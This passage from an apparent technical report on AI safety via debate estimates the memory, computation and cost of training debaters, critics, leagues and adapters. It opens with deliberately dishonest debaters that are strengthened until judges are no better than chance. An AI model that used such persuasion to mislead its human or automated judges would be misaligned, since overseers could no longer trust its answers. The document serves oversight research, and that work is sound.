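The formula can roughly correct for the difference in skill. A 95% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 500 points, so subtracting the honest debater's 300-point skill advantage leaves about 200 points from arguing for the truth. But Khan and colleagues found that the benefit of arguing for the truth changes with the debaters' skill, so the developer should still test against stronger dishonest debaters until the honest side wins only half its debates. In the example, this happens when the dishonest debater is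 200 points stronger. If its lead were any larger, the judge would be less accurate than a coin toss.

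## What does each design cost in memory and computation?

Giving the critic its own weights doubles the memory needed for training if all the weights in both debaters are trained, but adds less than a tenth if the debaters are adapters on one frozen model. Either way, it adds little computation, because the debaters still write and learn from the same amount of text. A league of adapters also fits in modest memory, but each extra learner adds computation because it needs its own debates.

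### Memory

Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. The 12-byte figure comes from RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training large models. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For a model with 30 billion parameters, an adapter 1% of that size therefore takes 4.8 GB to train, on top of 60 GB for the frozen base.

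| Design | Fully trained models | Adapters on one base |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 480 GB | 65 GB |
| Frozen critic | 540 GB | 65 GB |
| Separate weights | 960 GB | 70 GB |
| League with twelve learners | 5,760 GB | 118 GB |
| Storage for 100 snapshots | 6,000 GB | 60 GB |

These figures leave out activations and any extra copies of the weights used to generate text, so real runs need more memory. Snapshots can stay on disk until they are used in a match. If they are stored as adapters, all 100 snapshots together take up only as much space as one copy of the base model, so they could stay in memory. If the frozen critic is the starting model, it needs no extra memory, because it is the base model with the proposer's adapter switched off.

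Adapters can be less than 1% of the size of the base model. La Malfa and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender on models with up to 35 billion parameters. The adapters and their optimizer added about 0.5 GB of memory, and one graphics processor (GPU) with 180 GB was enough for the training.

Kenton and colleagues are right that separate weights would double the memory footprint if both debaters are fully trained and stay on the GPUs together. A developer who trains one debater at a time can move the other's optimizer state off the GPUs. The other debater's weights, which take 60 GB, have to stay because it still writes its side of each debate, so the total falls from 960 GB to about 540 GB.

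Moving that state takes time. RadixArk needed 24 seconds to move everything off the GPUs for a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters, and 8.9 seconds to bring it back. Keeping the optimizer state on disk throughout cut these times to 5.2 and 1.3 seconds but made each weight update slower. Swapping every few updates would be practical, though less convenient than adapters.

### Generating debates and learning from them

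The smaller experiment with Qwen3-30B debaters gives a useful price for debate training. Each step had 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. In the longer version, a debate contained six pieces of text, including private reasoning, of up to 768 tokens each. The researchers estimated the cost of a step from the prices they paid:

| Work | Tokens per step | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
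| Reading prompts and earlier turns | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Learning | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

Each step costs about $2.60, which the researchers rounded to $250 for a 100-step run. Comparing four designs with three random seeds each would cost about $3,000. The price is low partly because this model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory. The researchers warn that a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

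The same prices give a rough comparison of the designs. Suppose every learner gets as many training turns per step as each debater did in that experiment, unless the table gives it fewer:

| Design | Cost of 100 steps, without the judge |
|---|---|
| Shared or separate weights | $260 |
| Frozen critic | $190 |
| Past opponents in half of all debates | $300 |
| League of twelve, with equal training | $2,300 |
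| League of twelve, with ten exploiters trained a quarter as much | $860 |

A frozen critic saves only about a quarter of the computation because it still has to read and write. Using past opponents takes slightly more computation. Only one side learns from those debates, so the developer needs a third more debates for the same number of training turns. The league estimates are somewhat high because two current members could both learn from the same match.

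Kenton and colleagues' procedure changes this comparison because it trains only one turn of each debate. Keeping past opponents therefore requires more storage but no extra debates. Freezing the critic also frees up the half of each batch that would have trained it, so the developer can either halve the batch or train the proposer twice as much with the same number of debates.

The fourfold cut in learning rate that Kenton and colleagues use to keep two-player training stable is a less obvious source of extra computation. Together with the halved batch, it means that the proposer's solutions move the weights roughly an eighth as far per step as in single-player training. This estimate is crude because optimizers rescale their updates. Kenton and colleagues report that debate took more steps to reach its peak, but not how many more. Separate weights would still leave two learners, so they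 might need the same cut, whereas training against a frozen critic might not.

### Judge calls

The number of judge calls depends on the number of debates and the votes per debate, not on whether the debaters share weights. With the eight votes per debate that Kenton and colleagues used, a training step with 512 debates would need 4,096 calls. Their single-player baseline also used eight votes, so debate adds no calls per solution, although the judge has more to read.

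The judge can still account for much of the computation. Early in the baseline runs, its explanations were about 3,000 words long, so eight votes on one solution totaled about 24,000 words. A critique was at most 150 words, plus the critic's private reasoning. The judge was a smaller model, so each word took less computation, but a developer who counts only the debaters' text could badly underestimate the total. Averaging over sixteen critiques of each solution might make a frozen critic more reliable, but it would multiply both the critic's writing and the judge calls by sixteen.

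### What leagues have cost

AlphaStar is the best-documented example of how much computation a league needs. Vinyals and colleagues trained each of its twelve agents for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's AI processors, with eight cores each, for a total of nearly 17,000 device-days. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so three quarters of that computation went to agents that existed only to improve the other three. The league needed little memory because each network had just 139 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all twelve would take about 27 GB, less than a tenth of what training every parameter of one 30-billion-parameter model takes.

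Han and colleagues divided their computation less evenly than in AlphaStar. Their main agent trained on 32 GPUs and each of its eight exploiters on 8, so the main agent received a third of the training hardware, compared with a quarter for AlphaStar's three main agents together. Another 48 GPUs computed moves during games. Training lasted 57 days and produced 583 stored agents.

Cutting the exploiters' share of computation can leave them with too little training. Han and colleagues found that such exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent after a reset, but giving them as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters would have taken more than ten days per training period. They therefore let some exploiters continue from earlier versions that could still win a fair share of games. They also point out that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with its main agents later in training,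 and conclude that the computation should have been used elsewhere. But we would also expect exploiters to fail if the main agents had become robust, so their failure doesn't by itself show that the computation was wasted.

For language models, adapters can reduce the time a league takes. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained eight adapters on one 7-billion-parameter model. Four "teachers" wrote programming problems, four "students" tried to solve them, and a program checked the answers. Each adapter received as much training as the single model in a comparison run, but the league took only 1.31 times as long on the same eight GPUs. Because the adapters shared a base model, the software could process text for several of them in one batch. The single model probably left much of the hardware idle, so a developer whose GPUs are already busy can expect to save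 less time.

Testing first whether debaters cycle through the same strategies would cost about $47 at the Qwen experiment's prices, excluding judge calls. That covers 50 debates for each of the 400 pairings of saved proposers and critics. The cost is low because the test requires no training on the debates.

### What distillation adds

Distilling the honest side's answers into a student happens after debate training, so the student can reuse the debaters' memory. Fully training the student needs 480 GB. This doesn't raise peak memory use if the debaters were also fully trained, but it is about seven times what a pair of adapters needed.

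Most of the computation goes into collecting answers. At the same prices, debates on 100,000 new questions would cost about $230, again not counting the judge. If the judge accepted 75,000 answers of up to 768 tokens, training the student on them once would cost about $20. The developer could save money by reusing transcripts from training, since 100 steps produce 51,200 debates. However, these debates cover fewer questions and include answers from weaker versions of the proposer. A student that starts from random weights would cost far more to train.

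### What adapters give up

An adapter may learn less than a full model because it has far fewer trainable parameters. However, the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that even very small adapters do about as well as full training in reinforcement learning. One explanation is that rewards carry little information, so a model needs little capacity to learn from them.

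The closest evidence to debate, where a language model supplies the reward, is less favourable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares full training with adapters under three versions of the reward:

| Reward | Full training | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| Second judge alone | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Best combination of judges | 0.330 | 0.295 |

Full training benefited from better rewards, but the adapters scored the same with all three rewards. If this also happens in debate, an adapter might benefit less from the better verdicts that a critic makes possible. But the adapters' answers were two to four times shorter on average, which could help when a judge favours long answers.

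Making the adapter larger doesn't necessarily help. An adapter's size grows with its rank, the smaller dimension of its two matrices. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on difficult maths problems did about equally well with ranks from 1 to 32. Accuracy was 78.1% at rank 8 and 73.1% at rank 64, then collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. Larger batches made the collapse begin at lower ranks. The rank-8 adapter had 22 million parameters, so one with 1% of the model's parameters would have a rank of about 30, near the top of the 1 to 32 range where accuracy was stable.

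That sweep used a single random seed, and the collapse doesn't always happen. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) reports that raising the rank from 8 to 128 changed the average reward by only 0.02, though with a much smaller model, easier maths problems and a training method that also included distillation. A developer should therefore test several ranks before ruling out adapters.

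Kenton and colleagues trained all the model's weights, so their results don't show whether debate works as well with adapters. *PopuLoRA* provides some indirect evidence that it might. When a single model both wrote and solved programming problems, it drifted towards writing trivial ones. One teacher and one student with separate adapters avoided this and did better on most tests, although the pair received more training in total.

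### The cheapest way to separate the debaters

Two adapters on one frozen base give the most separation between roles for the memory they use. With either two adapters or two full copies, no parameter learns from both roles, but a second adapter adds 4.8 GB and a second full model adds 480 GB. Two full copies would give each debater more capacity to learn, but they start from the same weights, so their initial knowledge is no more varied than that of two adapters.

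If the proposer needs full training, the developer can still use an adapter for the critic. The proposer takes 480 GB, the critic's frozen base 60 GB and its adapter 4.8 GB, for a total of about 545 GB. This design uses 14% more memory than full training with shared weights, but it keeps the critic's updates out of the deployed model. The main risk is that the proposer will become too strong for the critic, which has much less capacity to learn. The developer could reduce the gap by occasionally replacing the critic's base with a copy of the latest proposer, but the old adapter might not work well with the new base, so the critic would probably need some retraining each time.
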